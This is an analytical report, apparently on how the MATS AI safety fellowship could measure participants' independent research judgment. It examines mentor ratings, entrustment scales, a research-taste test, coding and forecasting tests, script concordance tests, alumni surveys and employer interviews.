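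Hall and colleagues describe first-author papers as a measure of independent work, but their method could not show independence. They searched for papers by the student's name together with the PhD advisor's, so they did not count papers written without the advisor. The study is good evidence that supervisors can recognize people who will be productive under another supervisor, but it does not show whether they can recognize people who will make good decisions on their own.

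Referees also had an advantage over MATS mentors as raters, because they usually had no share in the papers the student went on to write. MATS could get similarly independent ratings by asking later supervisors to rate alumni without seeing the original mentor's scores. If the two sets of ratings agreed, neither generosity nor shared credit would be likely to explain the agreement.

### Asking how much supervision someone needs

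Doctors who train other doctors must decide when a trainee can work alone. Many medical programs record these decisions on an entrustment scale, which describes how much supervision a trainee needs for a particular task rather than how good the trainee is. *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States by Sex, Ethnoracial and Intersectional Group* uses ratings from 15 programs that used a five-level scale between 2021 and 2024. The table shows the levels of that scale beside a possible version for research decisions.

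| Level | Medical trainee | Research version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | May only observe | The mentor decides and explains the decision |
| 2 | Does the task with direct supervision and coaching | The participant and mentor work out the decision together |
| 3 | Does the task with indirect supervision and discusses the information | The participant decides, and the mentor checks every decision before work goes ahead |
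| 4 | As level 3, but may need discussion only in selected complex cases | The participant decides and consults the mentor only about unusually hard cases |
| 5 | Does the task without supervision | The participant decides alone |

A mentor would give separate levels for choosing a problem, choosing the next experiment, interpreting results and deciding when to stop. The mentor in the sycophancy example might give level 4 for the next experiment, because the control was excellent, but only level 2 for interpretation. A single score of 7 would not show that the participant should practice interpreting results.

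A research program could also copy some details from medical education. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance*, supervisors first had to state whether they had directly observed the student and felt comfortable making the decision. They could choose "Unable to Evaluate", and their answers did not affect the student's grade. "Unable to evaluate" would be the honest rating of problem choice for the participant who was handed a project. If the ratings did not affect decisions about the extension, participants would have less reason to hide their mistakes.

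The wording of the question matters too. In *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation*, teachers imagined supervising the same occupational therapy trainee again on a similar task and chose how they would assign it. Mentors could answer the same question about their next project. They may find it easier to predict their own behavior than to decide whether to rate someone a 7 or an 8.

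Entrustment ratings can measure change if supervisors repeat them. The pediatric programs recorded levels twice a year. In *Simulation training for emergency skills*, hospital consultants judged, before and after a course, how much supervision each intensive-care trainee needed. But the consultants knew the trainees had taken the course and may have expected them to improve. MATS mentors would have the same problem at the end of ten weeks.

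*Guidelines: The do's, don'ts and don't knows of direct observation of clinical skills in medical education* reports growing evidence that entrustment scales may work better than scales running from "poor" to "excellent", but cautions that "the verdict is still out". It cites a British study in which Crossley and colleagues rewrote the scale for a standard clinical assessment to describe stages of a trainee's development. The new scale was more reliable and more acceptable to its users. This supports clearer descriptions in general, but only indirectly supports a scale about supervision.

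Research decisions would also be harder to rate than many clinical ones. A supervisor can compare a trainee's treatment of a common illness with established practice, but a mentor has no such standard for whether an odd layer in a network is worth another week of study. The mentor is likely to trust a participant who makes the choices the mentor would have made and to distrust one who disagrees, even if that participant is right. A cautious mentor will also keep checking decisions that a more relaxed one would leave alone.

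If mentors recorded a few of their disagreements with participants, researchers outside the project could compare the two proposals in each case without knowing who made which. A participant whose proposals were often preferred would have shown good judgment, even if the mentor still wanted to check every decision.

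## Can research judgment be tested directly?

In a test, everyone faces the same decisions and no mentor corrects their answers. A test can therefore show who made each decision, whereas papers, proposals and mentor ratings rarely do. Establishing which answers are good is harder, because someone has to already know the right decision or find it out later.

### The MATS research-taste test

MATS used a research-taste test in admissions for cohort 10.0 (summer 2026). In this structured exercise, applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. The test was optional for each mentor's stream. Of the 791 applicants who reached the final stage of the empirical track, 393 took it (394 according to another page of the same analysis). They received a score for each of two parts, a final score and a label.

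An applicant to the next cohort describes a similar test in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. The test took about an hour and a half and used a fictional scenario about AI. The applicant had to come up with hypotheses and decide which follow-ups to do first. They thought the aim was to see who could reason well without being overconfident or fixating on irrelevant information.

The table shows how the 10.0 applicants did and how many of them were on at least one stream's ranked list of people it wanted.

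| Label | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 26 (47%) |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 49 (28%) |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 19 (21%) |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 6 (12%) |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 64.2 | 3 (12%) |

Among applicants without a flag, the share that streams ranked rose with each higher label, but only the gap between the top two labels is too large for chance to explain easily. Of the 103 ranked applicants, 77 came from outside the top group. The final score predicted who would be ranked with an AUC of 0.634 (95% interval 0.570 to 0.694). The AUC for honest applicants is probably a little higher, because the flagged group had high scores but was rarely ranked.

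For the same people, MATS's score for the rest of the application had an AUC of 0.624. That score is 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. It had almost no correlation with the test (0.03), so the two together should predict better than either alone. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* estimates the gain from adding the test at 0.045, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.095.

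The correlation of 0.03 between the test and the application score could mean that the test measures judgment and the application score measures everything else, which would be good news. But it is also a reason for doubt, because people with strong research skills should have at least slightly better judgment than people without them. The test may partly measure skill at written exercises, and range restriction may have hidden a relationship.

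The test measures something consistently. According to *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, its two parts correlate at 0.64, which by the Spearman–Brown formula gives the whole test a reliability of about 0.78. But both parts concern the same scenario, so someone who finds nanobots easy to think about would do well on both. Medical examiners call this case specificity, and *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) warns that success on one case poorly predicts success on another. The May 2026 analysis recommends cutting the test to one part to save applicants' time. Replacing the second part with an unrelated problem wouldn't save time, but it would show whether applicants who do well on one problem also do well on another.

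A more serious weakness is that the test predicted how streams ranked applicants, which depends on many things, including coding ability and interest in the mentor's topic. The May 2026 MATS analysis also suggests that streams saw the test results, so if mentors trusted the scores, even a worthless test would have predicted their choices.

A comparison with later performance would be more informative, but cohort 10.0 had no mentor ratings in May 2026. Even with ratings, the comparison would mostly show whether the test distinguishes good participants from very good ones, because streams ranked only six people from the lowest group.

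### A coding test that predicted only admission

MATS has already used one test, the commercial coding assessment CodeSignal, that predicted admission but not performance. CodeSignal measures execution, and applicants to cohorts 7.0 to 9.0 all took the same version. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with admission and, for those who took part, with the combined mentor rating. The intervals in the table are approximate and were calculated by the same method as those for the research plans.

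| Cohort | AUC for admission | Participants with a rating | Correlation with mentor rating | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.16 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 | −0.40 to 0.05 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 | −0.21 to 0.25 |

Mentors rate only the people MATS admits, but the narrower range of coding scores in that group is a weak defense of the test by itself. Across the three cohorts, about 11% of applicants with a coding score were accepted, and coding scores predicted acceptance with an average AUC of 0.73. If scores are normally distributed, these figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.43 between coding scores and the overall impression that decided admission. Selection of that strength would reduce a true correlation of 0.30 between coding scores and mentor ratings only to 0.28.

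But applicants with weak coding scores needed other strengths to get in, and this can hide much more. Suppose the overall impression correlates at 0.5 with later mentor ratings. This is plausible but generous, because it is slightly above the average correlation for application data in *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, and small samples inflate such figures.

| True correlation among all applicants | Expected correlation among participants |
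|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 |

In the three cohorts combined, the correlation between coding scores and mentor ratings is −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.05. Range restriction could therefore hide a weak relationship, but probably not a correlation of 0.3 or more.

The separate ratings suggest that other strengths made up for weak coding. Coding scores correlated at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 with ratings of participants' commitment to MATS's mission, as one would expect if MATS admitted some weak coders because they cared a lot about AI safety. A coding test should best predict ratings of research execution, but those correlations were −0.09, −0.08 and −0.04, too close to zero to help MATS distinguish between participants.

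CodeSignal scores didn't do much better at predicting results on another practical test, a five-hour research-engineering exercise used in a MATS stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly. According to *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the two companies designed the exercise independently of MATS's scoring. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that CodeSignal scores correlated at 0.15 with results on the exercise among 87 applicants, which is compatible with no relationship.

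The admission figures of 0.70 to 0.78 aren't directly comparable with the research-taste test's 0.634, because they come from a much broader pool and were raised by a scoring rule that gave zero to anyone who cheated. In the final stage for cohort 10.0, a custom version of CodeSignal had an AUC of 0.606. The research-taste test has therefore only predicted mentors' choices about as well as CodeSignal, and three cohorts of CodeSignal results show that a test can do this while revealing little about performance.

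### When applicants use AI

The 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 on the research-taste test, about the same as the top group's 64.4. Some of them may have had excellent judgment of their own, but we can't tell from their scores.

If graders caught half of the applicants who misused AI, another 24 went undetected and received ordinary labels. Most of those 24 would probably have been in the top group, which had only 55 members. A program that measured learning with an unsupervised test would have a similar problem, because participants who got better at using AI tools would seem to have gained judgment.

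MATS ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, as *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* explains. Such software can catch only some AI use, because an applicant can ask a model which hypothesis to test first and then write the answer in their own words.

AI may be less helpful for choosing between ideas than for writing about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of 92 pairs, and the other models' results were consistent with chance. The paper estimates that other experienced researchers would agree on 77%. A model can apparently help someone produce an answer that looks like good judgment without being able to predict what good researchers prefer. Tests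 that ask people to choose between ideas may not stay resistant to AI help, since Fable 5's agreement rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason.

A program could supervise the test, or follow it with a conversation where the applicant has to defend an answer and respond to a new result. The applicant to cohort 11.0 had a roughly similar 25-minute interview, which involved presenting a paper received the day before and answering questions about a research idea from the application. A program could also let everyone use the same AI tools, but if most answers then scored about 64, the test would barely distinguish between applicants.

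### Forecasting experiments

A forecasting test avoids grading by opinion, because an experiment provides the answer. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built one in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using conference papers that compare several methods on the same benchmarks. In a typical item, the test-taker reads descriptions of two jailbreaking methods, which are ways to make a language model do what its developers trained it to refuse. The test-taker then predicts which method will succeed more often on most of the benchmarks. If the first method wins on two of three benchmarks, it is the correct answer.

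Wen and colleagues gave 45 such pairs to 25 language-processing researchers, five for each of five topics. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction, and the majority view was right for 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as chance. The experts may still have some skill that the test didn't detect, because the margin of error with so few pairs is about 15 percentage points, and Wen and colleagues describe this subset as challenging.

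The best researcher on each topic did better, getting 60.0% right overall. This isn't evidence that some researchers had good taste, because Wen and colleagues picked the best ones by their scores on the same pairs. The best of five people guessing independently on nine pairs would get 69% right on average. The researchers agreed with their own majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for groups of five people tossing coins.

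These results suggest that a test for individuals would have to be long. Measuring one person's accuracy to within 7 percentage points would take about 190 pairs, or 29 hours at the researchers' pace.

Test-takers could also use AI to do well on forecasting tests. Ordinary models did no better than chance, but Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding papers. It got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right and 77% of the full set of 1,585. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that cheaper models with similar training can match or beat the leading general models.

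A test-taker could look up published results, so a fair test needs unpublished ones. Wen and colleagues' system got 63.6% right on 33 unpublished pairs from projects that Si and colleagues had paid researchers to carry out.

The bigger limitation for alignment is that Wen and colleagues left out papers that aimed to understand or rethink something, because such papers rarely have a winner. Much interpretability research fits this description. A person could also be excellent at predicting which jailbreak works best without knowing whether the field needs another one.

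### Agreeing with a panel of experts

Doctors often have to act before anyone can know the right answer. Medical schools have developed a test of judgment in these situations, the script concordance test, which measures how closely a student's interpretation of new information matches that of experienced doctors. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 63-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department with weakness on her left side. The student is considering a brain metastasis and then learns that a CT scan without contrast is normal. The student rates how this result changes the likelihood of a metastasis, on a scale from −2 (almost ruled out) to +2 (almost certain).

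The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose that on a panel of 15 doctors, nine choose −1, five choose 0 and one chooses −2. A student then gets 9/9 = 1 point for answering −1, 5/9 = 0.56 for 0, 1/9 = 0.11 for −2, and nothing for a positive answer.

A research version could use the sycophancy project. The participant believes the probe detects the model's switch to a wrong answer, then learns that the probe responds just as often when the user's suggestion is correct. The participant then judges how much less likely this makes the original explanation. Sixty such questions take about an hour, according to Fournier and colleagues, and questions on which the panel partly disagrees best separate people with different levels of experience. In a radiation-oncology test that Lubarsky and colleagues reanalyzed,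 students averaged 51.6% and doctors in specialist training averaged 71.2%.

*Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, 2013) argues that the test's scoring makes the answer key logically inconsistent and that studies of its reliability had ignored differences between panels. It also shows that students could greatly improve their scores by never choosing −2 or +2. In the data reanalyzed for the paper, answering 0 to every question would have beaten most of the real examinees.

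That result came from one test with a panel of only eight, so Lubarsky and colleagues tried the same strategy on three tests with at least 15 panelists each. Answering 0 to every question no longer beat most people, but it still scored between 52% and 53%. In radiation oncology, this was slightly higher than the average score of students who answered honestly.

Test writers can reduce the problem by including fewer questions to which most of the panel answers 0, but these questions measure whether someone recognizes irrelevant information. That skill saves researchers weeks, for example when one layer of a network behaves oddly for no important reason.

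Scores also depend on who is on the panel. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* scored the answers of 985 French students against three panels of 20. The median score was 69.1 with a panel of doctors in training, 67.1 with less experienced physicians and 65.4 with experienced ones. The differences are small, but a student can gain points by thinking like a doctor in training.

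Choosing a panel would be harder in alignment research. Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience and had four of them score each of 135 AI-generated proposals. When two proposals addressed the same question, researchers initially agreed on the better one only 53% of the time. They then discussed their scores in pairs, and Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's judgments with those of the pair they had not spoken to. Overall agreement didn't improve (49%). It reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

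A panel can also agree on the wrong answer. If Wen and colleagues had used their experts' majority view as the answer key, the key would have been wrong on 23 of the 45 pairs.

### Scoring the decisions in an open problem

Predicting a winner or updating a hypothesis is only a small part of research. To find the other parts, Price and colleagues interviewed more than 50 scientists, engineers and doctors about a real problem each had solved, and produced a list of 29 decisions. Two of the researchers, Wieman and Price, explain in a chapter for the OECD how to turn the list into a test. They sort the decisions into six groups and illustrate them with the example of an ecologist who studied whether animal migration is changing.

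| Group | One of the decisions | The ecologist's version |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and goals | What is important in the field? | Is animal migration worth studying? |
| Framing | How can the problem be narrowed? | Should the study cover everything that migrates? |
| Planning | What should come first? | Where should the analysis start? |
| Interpretation | How believable is the information? | Can the published conclusions be taken at face value? |
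| Reflection | How well is the approach working? | Do the selected papers give the right kind of information? |
| Implications | What are the broader implications? | What do the findings mean for human effects on animals? |

The average interview revealed 85% of the 29 decisions, but the interviews don't show who makes them well. How experts made the decisions varied greatly between fields and individuals.

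Wieman and Price show that a test can easily remove the decisions it is supposed to measure. In one question on the 2015 PISA science test, which 15-year-olds take in many countries, students use a simulation to study the danger of running in hot weather. The instructions tell them to investigate how air temperature affects body temperature and specify how many measurements to collect. That leaves little to decide except how to vary the conditions and what to conclude.

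Wieman and Price would instead ask when it is dangerous to run and why. Students would say which variables might matter, what information they need and which assumptions are reasonable. A student who forgot about sweating would later be asked whether it matters, so that one omission didn't ruin every later answer. Markers would distinguish students who thought of a factor themselves from those who needed the prompt.

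The sycophancy project would fit this design well. Participants receive the 94% result, along with a fictional colleague's plan to write it up, and have to say what to do next. Those who ask at this point whether the probe responds to any suggestion from the user get the most credit. The next screen reveals that it does, and everyone has to design a control. Participants can't go back to change their first answers. Such a test takes 30 to 60 minutes and measures several of the decisions that can't be seen in the finished paper.

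Some evidence suggests that decisions of this kind matter. Wieman and Price cite a study in which first-year physics students who followed the list more closely tended to reach correct solutions. In simulations, students who paused after receiving new information did better than those who immediately tried something else. But these problems had known answers, and the participants were students rather than research fellows.

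Wieman and Price doubt that anyone can measure research decisions separately from subject knowledge, because experts rely on detailed models of their field to make them. This is a problem for a test that uses a fictional scenario about nanobots. Such a scenario is fairer to newcomers, but it leaves out much of the knowledge that a good alignment researcher would use.

They also reject any question on which experts give inconsistent answers. This is a sensible way to remove bad questions in physics or medicine, but in alignment it could remove most of the interesting ones if the disagreement Baig and colleagues found is typical.

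### Decisions that are hard to test

All these tests begin after somebody has chosen the problem. Wieman and Price's list does include judging a problem's importance and its fit with the researcher's expertise, but they consider these decisions relevant only at advanced levels. Comparing proposals, as researchers did in Baig and colleagues' study, comes closer to testing the choice of problem. But many people could recognize the better of two proposals without being able to come up with a good one.

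Persistence is just as hard to test. In a simulation, examiners could release disappointing results in stages and ask the participant after each one whether to continue. But the participant would not have spent three weeks on the idea, promised it to a mentor or told friends about it. Someone who sensibly gives up after ten minutes of a test might continue a failing project for months. Examiners would also struggle to mark the answer, because nobody knows what a researcher would have found by continuing.

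Tests that rely on experts will also penalize anyone who sees something the experts have missed. Unusual answers are more often wrong than right, so this has little effect on the average score. It matters more for a program that aims to produce a few people who will change the field's direction. Forecasting has an advantage here because an experiment can show that someone who disagreed with the experts was right.

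MATS could make a forecasting test from its own projects. Before running an important experiment, a participant would record the design and the possible results, and the rest of the cohort would predict the outcome. The questions would concern alignment, including interpretability, and nobody could look up the answers. A cohort has about 120 participants, so two experiments from each would provide about 240 questions. Answering 190 of them would give a participant a reasonably precise individual score and take about three hours a week for ten weeks.

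## What do alumni's later careers show?

A test lasts an hour or two, while a career gives researchers years to choose problems, abandon some and learn which choices were good. Records of those decisions would be excellent evidence of independent judgment, but MATS and others have mostly recorded where alumni work.

### The 2024 alumni survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programs (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023) about their careers, and 72 of about 157 replied (46%). Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on AI control, which aims to stop a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. One respondent (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities.

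The 78% is 56 people. About 85 alumni did not reply, and they are probably less likely to work in the field than those who did. The table shows how the share among all alumni depends on what they were doing.

| Share of non-respondents in alignment work | Share of all alumni |
|---|---|
| 78%, the same as respondents | 78% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 39%, half the respondents' rate | 57% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 0% | 36% |

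The lowest figures are probably too pessimistic. In a later recruitment message, MATS claims 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. If MATS looked up everyone, the people who ignored the survey can't have done much worse than those who answered it. But the claim covers more cohorts and a broader kind of work. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* also gives about the same figure for alumni in general, with no definition or sample size.

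The survey also asked what MATS had changed. During or since the program, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on LessWrong (45%), a discussion site without formal peer review. MATS reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, but it doesn't report how many chose each answer. MATS brought publication forward by more than six months according to 10%, and by one to six months according to 14%. Only 8% thought MATS had made their publication much better, but respondents who would not have published without the program had no basis for comparison.

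Fifty-four percent had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. When MATS asked how the program had helped in these hiring rounds, 49% chose better research or technical skills, 38% chose credentials that employers could recognize, and 8% said it had not helped.

An answer that combines research skills with technical skills is not much help here, because an alumnus who learned to write faster training code and one who learned to spot hopeless ideas would both have chosen it. The written comments are slightly more informative. One person said their greatest benefit was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", which resembles Nanda's account of how people learn taste but could also describe someone who just adopted a mentor's opinions. Another thought they would have improved more as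 an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. This suggests that MATS gave them practice in something other than execution, but not that they became good at it.

### Independent research is a form of employment

The survey's finding that 29% were researching independently is weaker evidence of independent judgment than it may seem, because "independent" here describes how someone earns a living. John Wentworth, an independent researcher himself, explains in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) that the word means self-employment. Independent researchers usually also set their own agendas, but he points out that some are technically self-employed while working with a mentor or for an organization.

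The survey category therefore doesn't show whether the research decisions are good or who makes them. A grant recipient may spend a year on a former mentor's idea, and an employee of a large company may choose every question they work on.

Many people also become independent researchers because they can't find a job. MATS followed up 18 of the 36 participants in the extension of its winter 2023–24 program about five months after it ended. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD and 17% had no paid position. Several were in transition or doing independent research while they looked for permanent work. Near the end of the extension, almost all of the 16 participants who described their plans had hoped to join an existing safety organization as their first or second choice.

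Most had aimed for a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to join one and did. The mentors' more optimistic predictions for the cohort could still be right, because the follow-up covers only 18 people and leaves out anyone who took a job instead of the extension. It does show that independent research was often not participants' first choice.

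The career plans in the 2024 survey are just as varied. One alumnus had about ten project ideas and intended to start with the quicker ones, especially those that other researchers could build on. Another had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. MATS could learn more about alumni's judgment by asking them who chose their current research question and who has the authority to stop the project.

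### The 2025 alumni survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The May 2026 analysis uses 106 of them, from people whose latest cohort was 4.0 or later. Participation was voluntary, and *MATS fellow selection* advises treating the results as an upper bound on the program's impact. The table shows how alumni thought MATS had helped them.

| How MATS helped | Alumni who named it |
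|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger resume | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Alumni named skill more often than any other benefit, although the analysis's written summary says that connections and stronger resumes "dominate the list" and that skill was named less often. The summary would be more defensible if it grouped connections, resumes and references, which together received 75 of the 126 mentions. But some alumni named more than one benefit, so those mentions could come from far fewer than 75 people.

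Only two more people named skill than named resumes, and again the survey did not separate research skill from technical skill. Even if all 32 who named skill meant judgment, they were reporting their own impression of it. The other three leading answers describe ways to get a job without any change in ability. For instance, a mentor's reference may help an employer recognize judgment that someone already had.

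The figures for employers are much less credible. The analysis lists 94% of cohort 8.1 respondents at an AI safety organization and 100% at a frontier lab. Across all nine groups in its table, the percentages correspond to 101 of 106 people at safety organizations and 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 people would have to be at both.

A member of Anthropic's safety team could belong in both categories, so some overlap would be reasonable, but an overlap of 81 people suggests that employers were sorted wrongly or that the figures count something other than current jobs. The written summary also doesn't match the table. It puts 50–80% or more of respondents at safety organizations, while every group in the table is at 83% or higher. Neither set of figures should be used as evidence until someone checks the original answers.

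The survey also covered funding received after MATS, which could be a sign that a funder believed in an alum's ideas. In cohorts 4.0 to 6.1, 33 of 43 respondents had received funding, compared with 16 of 63 in cohorts 7.0 to 8.1. The later share may be lower partly because recent alumni had had less time to apply and the analysis counted a missing answer as no funding. Later alumni may also have needed fewer grants, since MATS now pays for the extension itself, whereas participants in 5.1 generally needed an outside grant to join it.

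### Profiles of 647 fellows

Surveys miss people who don't answer. Christopher Clay tried to avoid this problem in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* by collecting 647 LinkedIn profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. He chose programs that he thought could lead directly to a job. Some, such as GovAI, mainly prepare people for policy work. But his dataset misses people who don't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field may be less likely to mention it.

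Clay estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. This is another reason to distrust the 2025 survey's figures for frontier labs, although the two samples differ. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment of what counted as AI safety, and considers it rough. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, recommends treating the estimate with caution and gives more reasons to think the true figure is below 80% than above it.

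Clay examined repeat fellowships more systematically and found that 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of these, 80 had done one before the fellowship that put them in the dataset and 72 did one after it, so 13 did both. He was surprised that more than 10% did another fellowship afterwards, since the programs are at a similar level. One reader replied that three months of funding and mentorship is enough for some people to change careers, but others need six.

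A second fellowship usually provides a second mentor, so it postpones the point at which an alumnus has to make decisions alone. Among MATS participants, 6.9% did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 20.2% at ERA, also a research fellowship. These rates are not a fair way to compare how well the programs prepare people to make decisions alone. MATS's extension may explain part of the gap, because a year at MATS counts as one fellowship while three months at each of two programs counts as two. The dataset also includes current participants, who have had no chance to do another.

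Clay found seven people who had moved directly between ARENA and MATS, which ARENA's early organizers had hoped would happen. Seven is probably an undercount because people are less likely to list junior programs on LinkedIn.

His list of questions for future research includes how many alumni remain in the field after one, two and three years, and how many would have entered it without a fellowship. He calls the second question the "golden egg" and asks for help with it. The audit *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no answer to it.

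Career records alone would not show whether alumni exercise independent research judgment. A LinkedIn profile lists an employer, a job title and dates, but a "research scientist" may direct a new line of work or run experiments that somebody else designed.

### What employers want

Employers know more about alumni than LinkedIn profiles show, because they see the work. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety and found a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can supervise only a limited number of people well, so organizations look for new staff who need little supervision.

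In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said that managers at some large AI companies have 10 to 20 people reporting to them. He said employers therefore ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and could soon manage others.

A fast-growing field would be short of independent researchers even if training programs worked perfectly, so a shortage doesn't by itself show that the programs have failed, though they may have. Kidd says that MATS and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, have been doubling in size every year, and that Anthropic's alignment science team has been tripling. Suppose a field doubles every year, nobody leaves, and everyone becomes an excellent supervisor after four years. Only one person in 16 has been there long enough to supervise, so each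 supervisor is responsible for 15 others. If the field triples every year, only one person in 81 has been there long enough.

New entrants add to the pressure. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. It also reports that research by BlueDot Impact confirmed the need for senior researchers. This support is useful because MATS has an interest in showing that the field needs more training.

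The interviews are stronger evidence against the idea that completing a program proves independence. Employers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who "execute well only under close supervision". They find this difficult even though they want to identify independent researchers and often have access to mentors' references. Participants may still have independent judgment that a short mentored project doesn't reveal.

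Their preferred solution is a longer period of observation and a standard evaluation from each mentor that covers research taste, speed of execution, communication and independence. MATS's combined mentor rating leaves out both taste and independence.

MATS reports that research taste may be the most essential and elusive skill, but that current demand is strongest for "Iterators", who quickly run experiments and develop ideas within an existing agenda. Kidd thinks good Iterators need strong research taste too, though their employer has usually settled the broad question before they arrive. A job as an Iterator is therefore good evidence that someone can carry out research, and perhaps that they have good judgment about experiments, but weak evidence that they can choose a problem.

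This may change as AI systems take over more of the routine work. Most of the technical organizations interviewed expect to place more value on "Connectors", who create new research agendas, within two years. If they are right, a job offer in 2028 might be better evidence of judgment than one in 2024, so the hiring rates of earlier and later cohorts would not be directly comparable.

### Which career events reveal judgment?

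Some career events are much stronger evidence of judgment than others. The table ranks five of them from least to most informative. The delays are rough estimates for someone who enters the field through a program like MATS, and exceptional people will reach these events sooner.

| Event | Time after the program | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a research job | 0 to 12 months | An employer expects useful work | Coding ability, a good reference, a paper shaped by the mentor |
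| Keeping the job | 1 to 3 years | A manager has seen the person's decisions and remains satisfied | Good execution of other people's ideas |
| Winning funding for one's own idea | 3 to 18 months | The person can propose a question that a funder finds convincing | A trusted reference, good writing, help from a mentor |
| Setting an agenda that produces results | 2 to 4 years | The person chose a good problem and made good decisions about it | Strong colleagues, luck, a topic that was already popular |
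| Supervising others whose work succeeds | 3 to 6 years | The person's decisions work across several projects | Exceptional trainees, luck |

Getting a job ranks last as evidence of independent judgment because employers rely heavily on credentials from the program. Kidd lists a mentor's reference, a paper and being selected among the credentials MATS provides. Treating the job as proof that the program worked therefore counts much of the same evidence twice. Keeping the job is better evidence because the employer has its own information by then, but a manager can correct the person's bad decisions just as a mentor can.

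Funding ranks higher because the applicant has to propose something, though the proposal may not be what persuades the funder. Wentworth summarizes a model from Oli, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, in which successful applicants usually have at least one of three things: an application that shows a real understanding of the problem and a strategy, a reference from someone the fund trusts, or published writing that shows the same understanding. He describes the first as rare. An alumnus with a well-known mentor could get a grant largely because of the mentor's reference. Si and colleagues also found that ideas experts like may not work.

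A second grant for the same line of work is more convincing, because the funder can see what the researcher did with the first one, but it takes longer to get. Wentworth quit his job in late 2018 and received his first grant in late 2019, although he thought someone with his background who already knew what they wanted to do could get a first grant in a few months.

The decisions involved in setting a research agenda are the hardest for programs to observe. MATS lists alumni who founded Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval in the EA Forum copy of its 2024 report. The Timaeus founder thought that something like its agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. Founders have clearly taken responsibility for choosing a direction, but whether they chose well depends on what their organizations discover. A new organization can raise money for years before anyone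 knows whether its direction was a good one.

Supervising others is the best signal of an alum's research judgment because it tests their decisions repeatedly and on different people. Suppose a good supervisor's projects succeed 60% of the time and a poor supervisor's 30%. A single project is twice as likely to succeed under the good supervisor, but at least three successes in four projects are almost six times as likely (48% compared with 8%). The comparison is fair only if the two supervise equally able people on equally difficult problems, which is rarely true when the best applicants can choose their mentors.

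MATS could already start collecting this evidence. Marius Hobbhahn, an alumnus who runs Apollo Research, is now a MATS mentor, so the program could follow both his decisions and the later work of the people he supervises. But few alumni are in this position, and they are the most successful ones, so studying them could show that some MATS alumni have excellent judgment but not how common it is.

Waiting for better signals also makes it harder to know what a program contributed. Someone who finished MATS in the summer of 2023 and supervises successful projects in 2028 has had five years of jobs, colleagues and mistakes to learn from. The program lasted ten weeks, about 4% as long.

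## How much of alumni success comes from selection?

A program that teaches nothing can still have excellent alumni if it admits excellent people. Imagine that 2,000 people apply, and that 200 of them (10%) will have successful research careers whether or not anyone trains them. The program scores the applications, admits the top 100 and teaches them nothing. The number who succeed depends on how closely the application score correlates with whatever makes a career successful. The table assumes that both follow a normal distribution.

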